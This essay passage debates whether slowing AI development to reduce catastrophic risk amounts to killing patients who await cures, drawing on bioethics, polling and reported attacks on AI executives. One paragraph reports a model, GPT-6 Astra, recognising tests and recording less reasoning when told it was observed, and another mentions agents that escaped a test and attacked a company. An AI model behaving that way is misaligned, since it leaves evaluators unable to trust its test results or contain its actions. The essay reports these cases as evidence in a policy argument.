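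Amodei is unusually open about the drawbacks of regulation for someone who wants it. He writes in his policy essay that it can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation, and that regulators often don't know enough to make complicated economic trade-offs. He thinks detailed AI laws in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless work while missing the real dangers, so Anthropic supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures, tests and accidents. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) adds that government action can destroy economic value, coerce people who doubt the risks and may be right, and worsen the problem it is meant to solve. He therefore wants the lightest rules that would work, and in November he still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits.

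Coercion counts against slowing AI even if it causes no deaths. Barnett starts from a presumption of liberty, which he credits with lifting billions of people out of poverty, and points out that society as a whole can't be cautious without forcing some people to stop. But the appeal to liberty, for AI as for unproven drugs, works only if the danger is limited to people who accepted it.

Amodei's call for a slower pace also drew public opposition, including Kumar's *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*, an opinion piece published in TIME on 28 September 2026. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* raises the problem of checking compliance. A treaty can limit missiles because satellites can count them, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether the AI in it is training its successor or answering users' questions. If some developers cheat on a speed limit, the limit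 still delays the cures that honest developers would have contributed to, but it removes much less of the danger.

The same article cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries tend to capture the regulation meant to control them. A large company can afford compulsory tests more easily than a new competitor can, so it may gain from them. 404 Media similarly accuses Andreessen and other venture capitalists of gaining most when fewer people have a say about AI. Both suspicions are reasonable, but neither is evidence of whether a particular delay would save lives.

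### Safety learned through use

Barnett argues that planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them on a large scale, saw what went wrong and fixed it in later versions. He thinks abstract reasoning about the dangers and laboratory experiments helped much less. He sees the same pattern in language models, which have become better at doing what users want and at following safety guidelines. If he is right, a pause in AI development would delay safety improvements as well as cures.

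Aviation history supports Barnett only in part. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the plane in March 2019, and American regulators didn't let it carry passengers again until late 2020. Investigators learned about the fault from planes in use, but Boeing fixed it during a pause. Learning from use also takes time. A commenter on Barnett's post asked why someone who thinks society adapts to technology as it spreads would want it to spread faster, since that makes adapting harder.

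Barnett sees no evidence that today's models only pretend to behave well, and calls the idea a bare logical possibility. The tests of GPT-6 Astra make that view harder to maintain. 80,000 Hours reports that about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning after the testers told it someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The test results make good behaviour in tests much weaker evidence of safety, though they don't show that Astra was hiding anything. They also support part of Barnett's argument, because the testers could learn this only from a powerful model that already existed.

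### Would a halt ever end?

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, thinks people around her worry far too much about excessive regulation. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulation. She also worries little about badly designed rules, because she expects they would very often just slow AI down by accident.

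The numbers support Grace's claim for a short delay. Even if AI would prevent every death, the deaths from an unnecessary year of delay would be less than 1 per cent of the lives at stake in a catastrophe. But an unnecessary decade could mean 620 million deaths, and the likelihood of each mistake also matters. A 50 per cent chance of losing 620 million people is worse, on average, than a 2 per cent chance of losing everyone alive (310 million deaths against 164 million). Grace's claim is much easier to defend if future generations count as well. Bad rules might also take up safety researchers' time with paperwork without slowing AI down.

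Grace also thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long, because people won't forget about AI if it is as good as its supporters believe. She compares people who fear an endless halt to a man on fire who won't let her put him out in case he can never get warm again. She adds that people who oppose a halt for this reason are trusting themselves more than the people who would later decide whether to end it.

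On 30 November a LessWrong user argued the opposite in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026). In wolajacy's view, AI progress depends on computing getting cheaper and on investment growing, which happens only while investors stay confident. A pause would probably scare them off, and restarting would be difficult. Only cheaper computing would then move AI forward.

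By that argument, however, a halt would be long but not permanent. Suppose investment falls to a tenth of its previous level and the price of computing halves every two years. Developers could then afford the same training run again after about 6.6 years. If AI would have prevented a tenth of all deaths during that time, the delay would lead to about 41 million extra deaths. So AI development might start again after a halt, as Grace argues, and the wait could still be terrible, as wolajacy argues.

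Some past restrictions on technology ended quickly, while others lasted for decades. In 1974 biologists voluntarily suspended some experiments on combining DNA from different organisms. They soon resumed work under safety guidelines, and in 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made with the technique. But the United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of the noise, and no president ordered officials to lift the ban until 2025. The biologists wanted to continue their research, whereas the flight ban stayed in force until someone acted to remove it. A law that halted AI development could include an expiry date, so that legislators would have to vote to extend it. This would leave the decision to the future people Grace trusts, though they might let the law expire too early.

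### Facts and values

Much of the dispute between Barnett and Grace might be about facts, in that it would end if they agreed on all the probabilities. Barnett would accept a short delay that made extinction much less likely, but he doubts that delay would reduce the risk by much, and evidence could change his mind. How much medicine needs general-purpose agents is also a factual question, even if nobody can answer it before governments have to decide.

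Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* disagrees with both sides about the facts. Its two writers, who have long defended technology against environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe, see little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition. But they think governments and criminals could do terrible damage with AI, and that the necessary remedies are less sweeping than either people who predict AI catastrophe or their critics suppose. A reader who agrees might care about people's lives as much as Grace does and still want strict security rules without a long halt.

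Other disagreements would remain. Wolajacy thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, while a parent of young children could accept the same probabilities and find this view appalling. The two sides also differ over what to do when the evidence doesn't settle the question. Barnett would let developers continue unless someone gives good reasons to stop them, while Grace would much rather stop AI too much than too little. More research could make this choice less important, but until then someone has to decide whether to risk more deaths from disease or more deaths from AI.

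Who should make that decision is also a question of values. Brian Merchant, who wrote a history of the Luddites, told 404 Media that most critics of technology companies want more say in how Google's products affect their lives and don't want the company to disappear. Someone could agree with Andreessen about how many lives AI would save and still think the public should have a say in how fast it arrives.

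## May people choose to wait for a technology or refuse it?

A public that has a say in how fast AI arrives may choose a pace that leaves some patients without a cure. Some philosophers and scientists think people have no right to make that choice about medical research. They believe we have a duty to hurry, and that anyone who delays research is responsible for the deaths that result.

### The duty to hurry

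The bioethicist Savulescu (2015) argues in *Should bioethics "get out of the way of research"?* that if a disease kills 100,000 people a year, each year's delay in a cure leads to another 100,000 deaths, even though we can't identify the people who die. He has also written that whoever causes such a delay is responsible for those deaths. He mainly has in mind the committees that review a study's ethics before it may begin, which he thinks are often slow and worry about the wrong things.

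He was defending the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had told bioethicists to "get out of the way" in *The moral imperative for bioethics*. Pinker cites an estimate that disease and early death took 2.5 billion years of healthy life from people in 2010, about a third of the life they could have had. He would keep the rules that protect people in trials, but he wouldn't let anyone hold up research in the name of "dignity" or because of speculation about the distant future.

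Pinker also argues that nobody can predict technology more than a few years ahead, so policies based on such predictions will mostly do harm. This applies to hopes as much as fears, and he lists cancer treatments that made magazine covers and then proved disappointing. If we can't trust long forecasts, we have little reason to trust the one that AI will cure most major diseases within ten years, or a death toll based on it. He also expects medical advances to come slowly enough for people to deal with harms as they appear. That was reasonable to say about gene editing in 2015, but it is less reassuring about AI systems that help to build their successors.

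Dwyer (2015) accepted Pinker's arithmetic but objected that Pinker had given no case in which ethical scrutiny had led to such deaths. Savulescu describes one that comes close, a large 1980s trial called ISIS-2, which tested the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase on people who had just had a heart attack. Earlier studies, taken together, suggested that such drugs cut deaths by about a fifth. After some 4,000 of the eventual 17,000 patients had joined, the trial's monitoring committee saw "proof beyond reasonable doubt" that the drug worked. The researchers continued, partly because a large trial would convince more doctors. By the end, 238 more patients had died without the drug than with it.

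If those deaths were spread evenly over the trial, giving everyone streptokinase from that point on would have saved about 180 people. But a smaller trial might have convinced fewer doctors, and patients elsewhere would then have waited longer for the drug. So stopping early might not have saved lives overall, even though the drug was finished and there was good evidence that it worked.

Harris (2005), in *Scientific Research Is a Moral Duty*, argues that people have a duty to support medical research, for two reasons. We ought to prevent serious harm when we reasonably can, and preventing disease often takes research. We also benefit all our lives from vaccines, antibiotics and other results of earlier research, so it is unfair to contribute nothing. He compares taking part in medical research to jury service, which British courts can compel people to do. He prefers volunteers, though, and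 would accept compulsion only as a last resort.

*Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty*, a reply to Harris, agrees that research is an important good but argues that he has established only an *imperfect* duty. Such a duty requires people to help others but leaves them some choice about how. A woman who spends her weekends nursing the dying may have done her share even if she never joins a trial. Another critic, Iain Brassington, denied that Harris's reasons establish any duty to take part. Chan and Harris (2008) defended both reasons in *Free Riders and Pious Sons* and counted supporting research as one way of doing one's part.

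Even if Harris is right, it doesn't follow that anyone must develop AI quickly. He thinks research is mandatory when the goal is important, the subjects have given fully informed consent and the risk to them is small. Where the risk is large, he thinks it would almost certainly be unfair to conscript anyone, however much others stood to gain. A training run that might kill everyone puts 8.2 billion people at risk, and few of them have heard of it, let alone agreed to it. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible can still appeal to Harris, but their argument then depends mostly on that estimate of the risk.

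Another defence of speed is that innovation is valuable in itself, whether or not it saves lives. Brusseau's *Acceleration AI Ethics, the Debate between Innovation and Safety* compares two early image generators. OpenAI released Dall-E gradually and blocked some requests, while Stability AI let anyone use its Diffusion model without hard restrictions. Brusseau sees in Stability's approach an ethics that values innovation as we value art, for its own sake. On this view, critics must justify stopping a technology before developers have to justify building it, and the way to solve problems caused by AI is with more AI. For example, Stability offered $200,000 for the best deepfake detector while people went on using its model, which could produce deepfakes.

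Brusseau also treats uncertainty about what a technology will do as a reason to go ahead. He compares developers to travellers who buy one-way tickets to unfamiliar places because they want to change. Curiosity of this sort has led to many good things, but the traveller risks only his own future. If he could go only by taking everyone else with him, we would expect him to ask them first. Uncertainty is a good reason to try something when the worst result is small or easy to undo, because we learn from the attempt. That reason doesn't apply when the worst result is that everyone dies, because nobody would be left to learn.

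### Is medical progress optional?

In his 1969 essay "Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects", the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that society isn't obliged to pursue medical progress. He was considering what could justify using people in experiments for the good of others, and he distinguished averting a disaster from achieving a good. He thought a society may demand great sacrifices if a plague or an invasion threatens its survival. The steady number of deaths from cancer and heart disease is terrible for the people who die and their families, but in his view it doesn't threaten society's survival.

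As Queensborough Community College's *Human Experimentation* summarises the essay, he concluded that progress is an optional goal. He saw nothing sacred about its speed. He did not consider respect for people's rights optional, because a society that violates the rights of even a small minority undermines its own moral basis. *Beyond voluntary consent* (Fethe, 1993) supports his claim that, outside widespread medical emergencies, nobody has a duty to volunteer for experiments.

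Attitudes seemed to have changed by 2002, when a group of advisers to the US president discussed the essay at the President's Council on Bioethics' *Sixth Meeting*. The philosopher Alfonso Gómez-Lobo said that people now took the pursuit of health for granted, and that anyone who objected to a way of pursuing it had to justify the objection. Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, added that society treats only a certain kind of progress as nearly mandatory. In her view, it seeks miraculous new treatments more eagerly than it brings existing care, or decent housing, to people who lack them.

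Daniel Callahan, who founded the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, called this attitude the "research imperative". In his book *What Price Better Health?* (2003), he argues that biomedical research occupies an "unassailable moral fortress". According to Metapsychology's review of the book, he thought the imperative was cutting off public debate about science. He wanted people to weigh research against other social needs. His view has some force, since nearly five million children under five die each year, most of them from causes that doctors already know how to prevent or treat. But investors who put less money into AI probably wouldn't spend the savings on those children, so slowing AI wouldn't by itself save any of them.

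Progress isn't optional for Helen, the cancer patient who dies while a pause delays her drug. Janet Rowley, a cancer researcher on the President's Council, raised a similar objection to Jonas's essay. She thought it overlooked her colleagues' patients, who had tried every standard treatment and were desperate for anything new. Gómez-Lobo pointed out that Jonas does allow doctors to try an unproven treatment when the proven ones have failed. That exception doesn't help Helen, because her drug doesn't exist yet.

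Jonas's standard, whether society survives, is also odd. A society can survive a very large number of deaths if they are spread out enough, and would probably survive if it stopped treating diabetics. If a new virus began killing 62 million people a year, governments would call it an emergency. Disease, ageing and accidents already kill that many, and being used to those deaths doesn't make them less urgent for the people who die.

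But even in an emergency, people kept to some of the limits Jonas cared about. The developers of Covid-19 vaccines saved time by overlapping trial phases and starting production before they had the results, but they still asked volunteers for consent.

His claim about limits is therefore much more convincing than his claim that progress is optional. He was asking what researchers may do to people for the sake of progress, so his essay gives little support to anyone who blocks research that endangers nobody. Helen would have every reason to complain if someone blocked such research, but her need, however desperate, doesn't entitle researchers to conscript other people.

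### Gambling with people who haven't agreed

Pinker calls dignity a "nebulous" principle, and people do sometimes use the word to end an argument. Two of its meanings matter here. One is that nobody may use a person, or risk her life, merely to benefit others. The other is that people may decide together how they will live.

The first meaning draws heavily on Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means. Jonas worried that an experiment turns its subject into a thing for researchers to act on, and he didn't think a signed consent form was enough to prevent this. He thought the subject should understand and share the experiment's purpose. Researchers should therefore volunteer first, and the least informed and least free people should be recruited last.

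Harris mentions Barry Marshall, a scientist who swallowed the bacteria he suspected of causing stomach ulcers and made himself ill. AI developers can't limit the risk to themselves as Marshall did, because losing control of a superintelligence would endanger everyone.

Haggstrom therefore wants informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Requiring it from every person would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He is wary of the reply that people are confused about what they want and would favour a quick launch if they thought clearly. He calls that a kind of paternalism, and objects to it when the launch might kill everyone.

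A majority's agreement isn't consent in the usual sense, though. If 60 per cent of humanity voted for superintelligence, the other 3.3 billion people would still face a risk they hadn't accepted. Similarly, a vote by most of a hospital ward wouldn't count as one patient's consent to surgery. Haggstrom's proposal makes more sense as a fair way to take a decision that people can't take separately, which brings it close to the second meaning of dignity.

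We also often impose small risks on one another without asking, as when planes fly over houses or drivers pass pedestrians. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested that exposing someone to a risk can be acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. By that test, developers might not need a public vote if the risk were tiny and everyone could expect to share in the cures. But it is hard to call the system fair when a few companies decide how much risk everyone else will bear.

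An accelerationist can argue that if a launch needs the consent of the people it endangers, a pause needs the consent of sick people like Helen, who never agreed to wait. Savulescu similarly argues that it is coercive to deny a dying patient the choice to take an experimental drug.

One answer is that people can refuse a danger to themselves without anyone's consent, although they normally need other people's consent to put them in danger. In 1978 Robert McFall, who had a fatal bone marrow disease, asked a Pennsylvania court to make his cousin David Shimp donate marrow. The judge called Shimp's refusal morally indefensible but wouldn't force him to donate, and McFall died soon afterwards. By the same reasoning, people don't need Helen's permission to refuse to let a laboratory risk their lives.

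But Shimp refused only on his own behalf. If another donor had come forward, he would have had no right to stop her. A pause stops people who are willing to help, so Helen's complaint stands unless those people are endangering others.

People might also agree to a pause before they know who will fall ill. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of all deaths, a one-year delay would lead to roughly one extra death for every 1,300 people alive. Someone who doesn't know how healthy she will be might accept that risk in return for a larger cut in her risk of dying in a catastrophe, much as people buy insurance. Helen already has cancer, so the delay is a bad deal for her. Even if she would have agreed to it when she was well, she hasn't actually agreed to it.

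Focusing on consent can also distract people from the danger. Jesse Gelsinger died at 18 in a gene therapy trial for a disease he had only in a mild form. Savulescu thinks the researchers should have enrolled babies with the lethal form, who had much less to lose, and suspects that ethics committees care more about getting consent than about reducing expected harm. If he is right, a vote in favour of superintelligence wouldn't by itself justify a reckless launch.

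### Communities that choose their technologies

The Amish, a Christian group of more than 400,000 people in North America, are the best-known example of a community that decides together which technologies to use. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, they decided early in the twentieth century not to have telephones at home, and later allowed shared ones in small sheds outside so that people could call a doctor without giving up the habit of visiting one another. Many Amish communities let farmers use tractors to power machines at the barn but not to work the fields. Local congregations set their own rules and can change them after seeing how a technology affects the community.

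The Amish also use modern medicine. The Clinic for Special Children, which opened in Lancaster County in 1989, treats Amish and Mennonite children with rare inherited diseases and uses genetic tests to find the cause. Families help pay for it by holding auctions. A community can delay or refuse some technologies, such as television, and still accept medical advances such as genetic testing without contradicting itself, because the two affect it in very different ways.

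An accelerationist can point out that outsiders developed most of those cures. If everyone lived as the Amish do, there would probably be no machines for reading genes. Harris might call this free riding, although many Amish families have taken part in genetic research that helps other people too. The example shows that a small group can be selective while others keep developing technology, but we can't infer from it what would happen to medicine if everyone were equally selective.

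The Catholic Church makes a more general argument about choosing technologies. *Antiqua et nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, says that a person's dignity doesn't depend on skills or achievements, and that not every technical advance is genuine human progress. It supports using AI to help doctors diagnose patients or to bring care to isolated people, but warns against letting AI replace the relationship between patients and those who care for them.

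Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges for the defence of "human dignity, justice and labour". That November, he wrote to AI developers that innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation, and that every design choice expresses a vision of humanity.

Someone who agrees with the Vatican could still want AI development to continue, with AI for diagnosis arriving sooner and AI companions later, or never. The argument depends partly on religious beliefs, and a government can't delay an atheist's cancer drug because of a doctrine about creation. But people don't need to be religious to think they should discuss what they want from AI before it changes their lives.

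### Refusing for oneself and refusing for everyone

A competent adult may refuse medical treatment even if she will die without it. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, for example, and doctors generally respect this. But Witnesses have no right to stop other people from getting transfusions, and courts often order them for Witnesses' children.

Communities also make choices for children who haven't agreed to them. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have considered what the children themselves wanted.

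People can refuse most technologies individually. An Amish family can do without a car while its neighbours drive, though cars still sometimes hit Amish buggies. But if developers might lose control of a superintelligence, refusing to use it offers no protection, because a catastrophe would also kill people who had never used it. Neither going ahead nor stopping leaves everyone free to choose, since going ahead imposes the risk on people who would refuse it, and stopping imposes a wait on people who would accept it.

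One country's refusal may not achieve much either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two rival states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and pausing is as safe as possible. If losing control would be bad enough compared with losing the race, each state does best to pause whatever the other does. If the difference is smaller, each would rather pause if it could trust the other to do the same. If both fear losing the race more, they both race. Roussel and colleagues judge that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited but may be growing as people take the danger more seriously. Voters who want to wait may therefore need a foreign government to pause too, and they have no vote there.

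### What would count as public agreement?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

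The two conditions correspond roughly to the two meanings of dignity. If scientists were right to agree that superintelligence was safe, building it would no longer risk everyone's lives. The second condition would let people refuse even a safe superintelligence because they didn't want to live with it. If it could cure Helen's cancer and the public still refused it, the majority would be letting her die to protect its way of life when its survival wasn't in danger. That refusal would be much harder to justify. The public could also compromise by, for example, using the system for medicine and keeping it out of schools or workplaces.

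The Statement does not specify how strong the buy-in must be or which public must give it. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the institute in which 64 per cent of Americans believed that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and they add that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports this. The institute says the 64 per cent also includes people who think nobody should ever develop it. A patient who needs a cure that depends on superintelligence would have to wait under the first view and would never get it under the second.

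The wording of a question can change the result. In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause after telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one because of "profound risks to society and humanity". About 60 per cent supported it. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked about the same pause in more neutral terms, 51 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it.

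In a Gallup survey in the spring of 2025, 80 per cent of respondents said the US government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 per cent chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Because the question presented a trade-off, it is better evidence of what people would give up than the AP and NORC poll on whether AI is developing too quickly. But it combined AI safety with data security, so someone who chose the rules may have cared more about her data than about a catastrophe.

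All of these polls surveyed Americans, who are only about 4 per cent of the world's population. The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025 and found that, in the median country, 34 per cent of people were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, while 16 per cent were more excited than concerned. Many people were equally concerned and excited, and we can't tell from their answers whether they would want AI to arrive sooner or later. On this evidence, Haggstrom's solid majority has agreed to neither superintelligence nor a long halt.

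None of the questions about pace mentions patients who might die waiting. To find out whether people would accept a pause after considering these patients, a pollster would have to tell them roughly how many deaths a pause might cause, how many it might prevent and how uncertain both numbers are. The answers of seriously ill people would also be worth reporting separately, because these people are a minority in any national sample and have the most to lose from a delay.

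## What else would count as killing if delay did?

Voters might still choose a pause if they knew it would leave some patients without a cure. By Andreessen's standard, they would be voting for murder. One way to test that standard is to apply it to other choices that keep life-saving technology from people, including choices he and other investors make.

His two sentences set different standards. The first is about "any deceleration", which would cover everyone who could have sped AI up and didn't. The second is about AI "that was prevented from existing", which suggests that somebody has to have stopped it. An accelerationist who wants to accuse only regulators needs the second, narrower standard and a reason for drawing the line there.

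### Advertising and investment

Meta, where Andreessen sits on the board, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. It runs a huge number of AI chips and uses many of them to choose the posts and adverts that people see. It could use some of those chips to help find drugs instead, so by the broad standard Meta is killing people. The obvious defence is that Meta owns the chips and isn't stopping anyone else from looking for drugs.

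Ownership also excuses Anthropic, which postponed its own training run, but not a regulator, because a regulator restricts what other people do with their chips. Still, it would be odd if only ownership mattered, since Meta delays cures to make money and the regulator delays them to prevent deaths. We also don't usually think ownership excuses everything. For example, it would be wrong for someone who owns the only boat on a lake to refuse to lend it while a child is drowning.

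Investors have a similar defence. In 2022 Andreessen's firm raised $4.5 billion for a cryptocurrency fund. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for roughly $5,000. At that price the money would have saved 900,000 people, though the charities couldn't have spent so much equally well. The firm could reply that it had a special duty to seek the return its clients expected. That is a fair reply, but a regulator also has a special duty to protect the public. If a duty to clients can excuse an investor for not saving lives, a duty to prevent disasters should count for at least as much.

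### Patents

Drug patents are harder to defend, because a patent uses the law to stop other companies from making a drug. In 2000 a year of combination treatment for HIV typically cost more than $10,000, far beyond what most African patients could pay. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a year's treatment for $350. At the time, 39 drug companies were suing South Africa's government over a law meant to bring in cheaper medicines, but they dropped the case that April.

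If blocking a rescue by force is murder, enforcing those patents fits the description better than pausing AI does. The drugs existed, doctors knew they worked and a manufacturer was willing to supply them. The companies didn't want anyone to die, but neither does a regulator who pauses AI. The companies could also argue that Cipla would have had nothing to copy without their research, whereas a regulator didn't create the AI model it pauses. But a patent stops even a rival who discovers the same drug independently.

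The usual defence of patents is that companies wouldn't pay for research without them, and that some patients go without a drug now so that later patients will have more drugs. This may be true of patents in general, even if sales in poor countries paid for little of the research on HIV. A cautious regulator can defend a pause in the same way, since it delays some cures in order to prevent more deaths. Andreessen's firm invests in drug companies that depend on patents. Someone who accepts this reasoning for patents can't reject it in principle for a pause, and has to argue that the pause would prevent too few deaths.

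### Refused grants and safety tests

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turns down about four out of five grant applications. In the 1990s the biochemist Katalin Karikó repeatedly failed to get grants for her work on messenger RNA, and in 1995 her university demoted her. Her later discoveries with Drew Weissman made the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 possible. If she had got the money sooner, factories might have been ready to make them when the pandemic began, and many more people might have survived.

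Hardly anyone would call the reviewers killers. They couldn't have known what her work would lead to, and with a fixed budget they could fund her only by refusing someone else. The first excuse applies only partly to regulators, who don't know which project would have produced a cure but can foresee that a long halt will delay some cures. The second doesn't apply to them at all, because they could let every developer go ahead.

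But politicians can't use a fixed budget as an excuse, because they set it. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the NIH's budget by about 40 per cent. Someone who calls an AI pause murder but considers that proposal ordinary budgeting can point out that the cut would have left researchers free to find money elsewhere. That difference is real, but it wouldn't help a patient whose cure depended on an NIH grant.

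Safety tests delay treatments as well. Pfizer and BioNTech began the final trial of their Covid-19 vaccine in July 2020, and the FDA authorised it that December. More than 140,000 Americans died of the disease in between. There were too few doses to save most of them, but some would presumably have lived if the companies had skipped the trial and given the first doses to old people. The companies can answer that nobody knew in July whether the vaccine worked or how safe it was.

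If the companies had wanted to skip the trial and the FDA had made them run it, patients would have waited just as long, for the same protection. The companies might have had a complaint about being forced, but forcing them to run a justified test would not have been murdering patients. So a regulator who requires the tests that a careful developer would run anyway has the same defence as the developer, but that defence doesn't cover demanding useless tests or keeping developers waiting after good results.

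### Deaths from haste

If the expected deaths from delaying AI count as killings, so do the expected deaths from rushing it. The commentator at Fortune made a similar point in 2023 by asking about the lives AI "could just as theoretically end". With 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of risk that AI kills everyone amounts to 82 million expected deaths.

Suppose a developer skips a month of tests and raises the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by a hundredth of a percentage point. That adds 820,000 expected deaths. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of all deaths, getting it a month earlier saves about 517,000 people, which is fewer than the expected deaths added. If AI would prevent every death, getting it a month earlier saves more than five million people. But if delay counts as killing, the developer has still killed 820,000 people to save them, even if the catastrophe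 never happens.

It is absurd to say that someone has killed people when his gamble hurt nobody. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has wrongly endangered people, and the police may charge him with drunk driving, but he hasn't killed a fraction of a pedestrian. It is likewise more accurate to say that a reckless AI developer endangers people than that he kills them. We should be just as careful about deaths from delay, because they also depend on something uncertain, whether the AI would have worked.

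If haste does lead to deaths, it is closer to killing than delay is. On Foot's account, a developer who loses control of a lethal system has started the sequence that kills people, while a regulator who imposes a pause only allows deaths from disease. Accelerationists can reply that in some disasters a terrorist would use the model to kill, which would make the developer more like a careless arms dealer. That reply doesn't apply when the developer's own system escapes.

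Another accelerationist answer is that disease is real, while AI catastrophe is speculative. About 170,000 people do die every day, and no AI catastrophe has happened. But the claim that AI will cure people is also a forecast, and it is the one to compare with the forecast that AI will kill them.

Accelerationists are right that there is much better evidence that AI will help produce modest cures, such as a better cancer drug, than that it will end humanity. New drugs have been lowering death rates for generations, and a few that AI helped to design have done well in early trials. The evidence for catastrophe includes agents that escaped from a test and attacked a company, which is alarming but far less severe than extinction.

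However, a few better drugs wouldn't save tens of millions of people a year. The largest estimates of deaths from delay assume that AI will cure most diseases or reverse ageing, which no technology has ever done. Barnett himself argues that a system that could kill everyone would probably be capable of such cures. Someone who doubts that anyone will build such a system should therefore lower their estimates of both the deaths from delay and the risk that AI kills everyone.

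For example, suppose that if developers can build the system, a year's delay would lead to 62 million extra deaths but lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, saving 82 million people on average. Someone who thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that they can build it should reduce these numbers to 6.2 million and 8.2 million. Delay still saves more lives than it loses, by the same ratio. To change the result, an accelerationist has to argue that the system would be safer than this example assumes, or that a year of work would do less to make it safe.

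### What would the killing claim license?

In most legal systems people may use force to stop a murder, and may kill the attacker if nothing less will work. If a pause would murder 6.2 million people, someone might claim the right to attack the officials who enforce it, and other countries might claim the right to intervene as they would to stop a genocide. Few people who call delay "murder" accept these claims. Andreessen's firm, for example, has helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group that backs candidates who favour lighter regulation of AI. Funding such a group is a normal way to oppose a policy, but would be a strangely mild response to something one believed was mass murder.

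An accelerationist might answer that violence is allowed only as a last resort, and that attacking officials would lead to stricter rules. Most opponents of abortion who call it murder condemn attacks on clinics, partly for such reasons. But this answer implies that violence would be acceptable if it worked. Most accelerationists would presumably reject that, and say that people who lose a fair vote on AI should obey the law and try to win the next one. We treat mistaken policies that way, but we wouldn't ask anyone to put up with a murder until the next election.

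The same question arises for people who think AI developers may kill everyone. In a 2023 article for TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was proposing that states enforce an international agreement, not calling for private violence.

One man's alleged reasoning went much further. On 10 April 2026, according to prosecutors, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. He was carrying a document about "our impending extinction", AP reported (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*). It allegedly said that if he was going to advocate killing, he must "lead by example". Police say the document called for killing AI companies' chief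 executives and investors (Gold, 2026, *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail*).

Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. The document connects the attack to a fear of extinction but isn't evidence that any particular person's warnings caused it. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, said he had posted about 34 messages on its online forum, none of which explicitly called for violence. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. They evidently don't think their beliefs about AI justify violence.

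Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, responded to the attack by arguing that irresponsible criticism of AI has real consequences. The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn* reports that some of the company's technical staff disagreed publicly, and that one objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers". If Lehane is right, his warning applies equally to people who call regulators murderers. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports that some experts blame the industry's own "AI evangelism" for some of the extremism, because telling people that disruptive change is inevitable can make them desperate.

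Not every attack related to AI involves a fear of mass death. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at an Indianapolis councillor's front door and left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". McCabe (2026) studied the two attacks in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* and found no sign of a coordinated campaign, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026). The study covers only violence against AI, so it isn't evidence that accelerationists are more peaceful than their opponents.

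### Who has to justify what?

Deaths from delay still matter even if they aren't killings. Anyone who proposes a delay should say roughly how many people may die because of it and why they think it is still justified. Supporters of Amodei's waiting period, for example, could publish an estimate of the extra deaths, explain why they expect the lower risk of catastrophe to outweigh them, and say what evidence would persuade them to shorten the wait.

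It is reasonable to ask regulators to weigh costs and benefits. American presidents have required executive agencies to do so before issuing major regulations since 1981. AI developers don't have to do the same before they release a model. California requires the largest developers to publish summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks, but not to show that the benefits are worth those risks.

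The default, meaning what happens if nobody proves anything, determines who has to prove their case. Before 1962 an American company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected before a deadline, and since then it has had to wait for approval. If the evidence on a drug was inconclusive, patients could get it under the old rule but not under the new one. The default matters most when evidence is poor, as it is for advanced AI.

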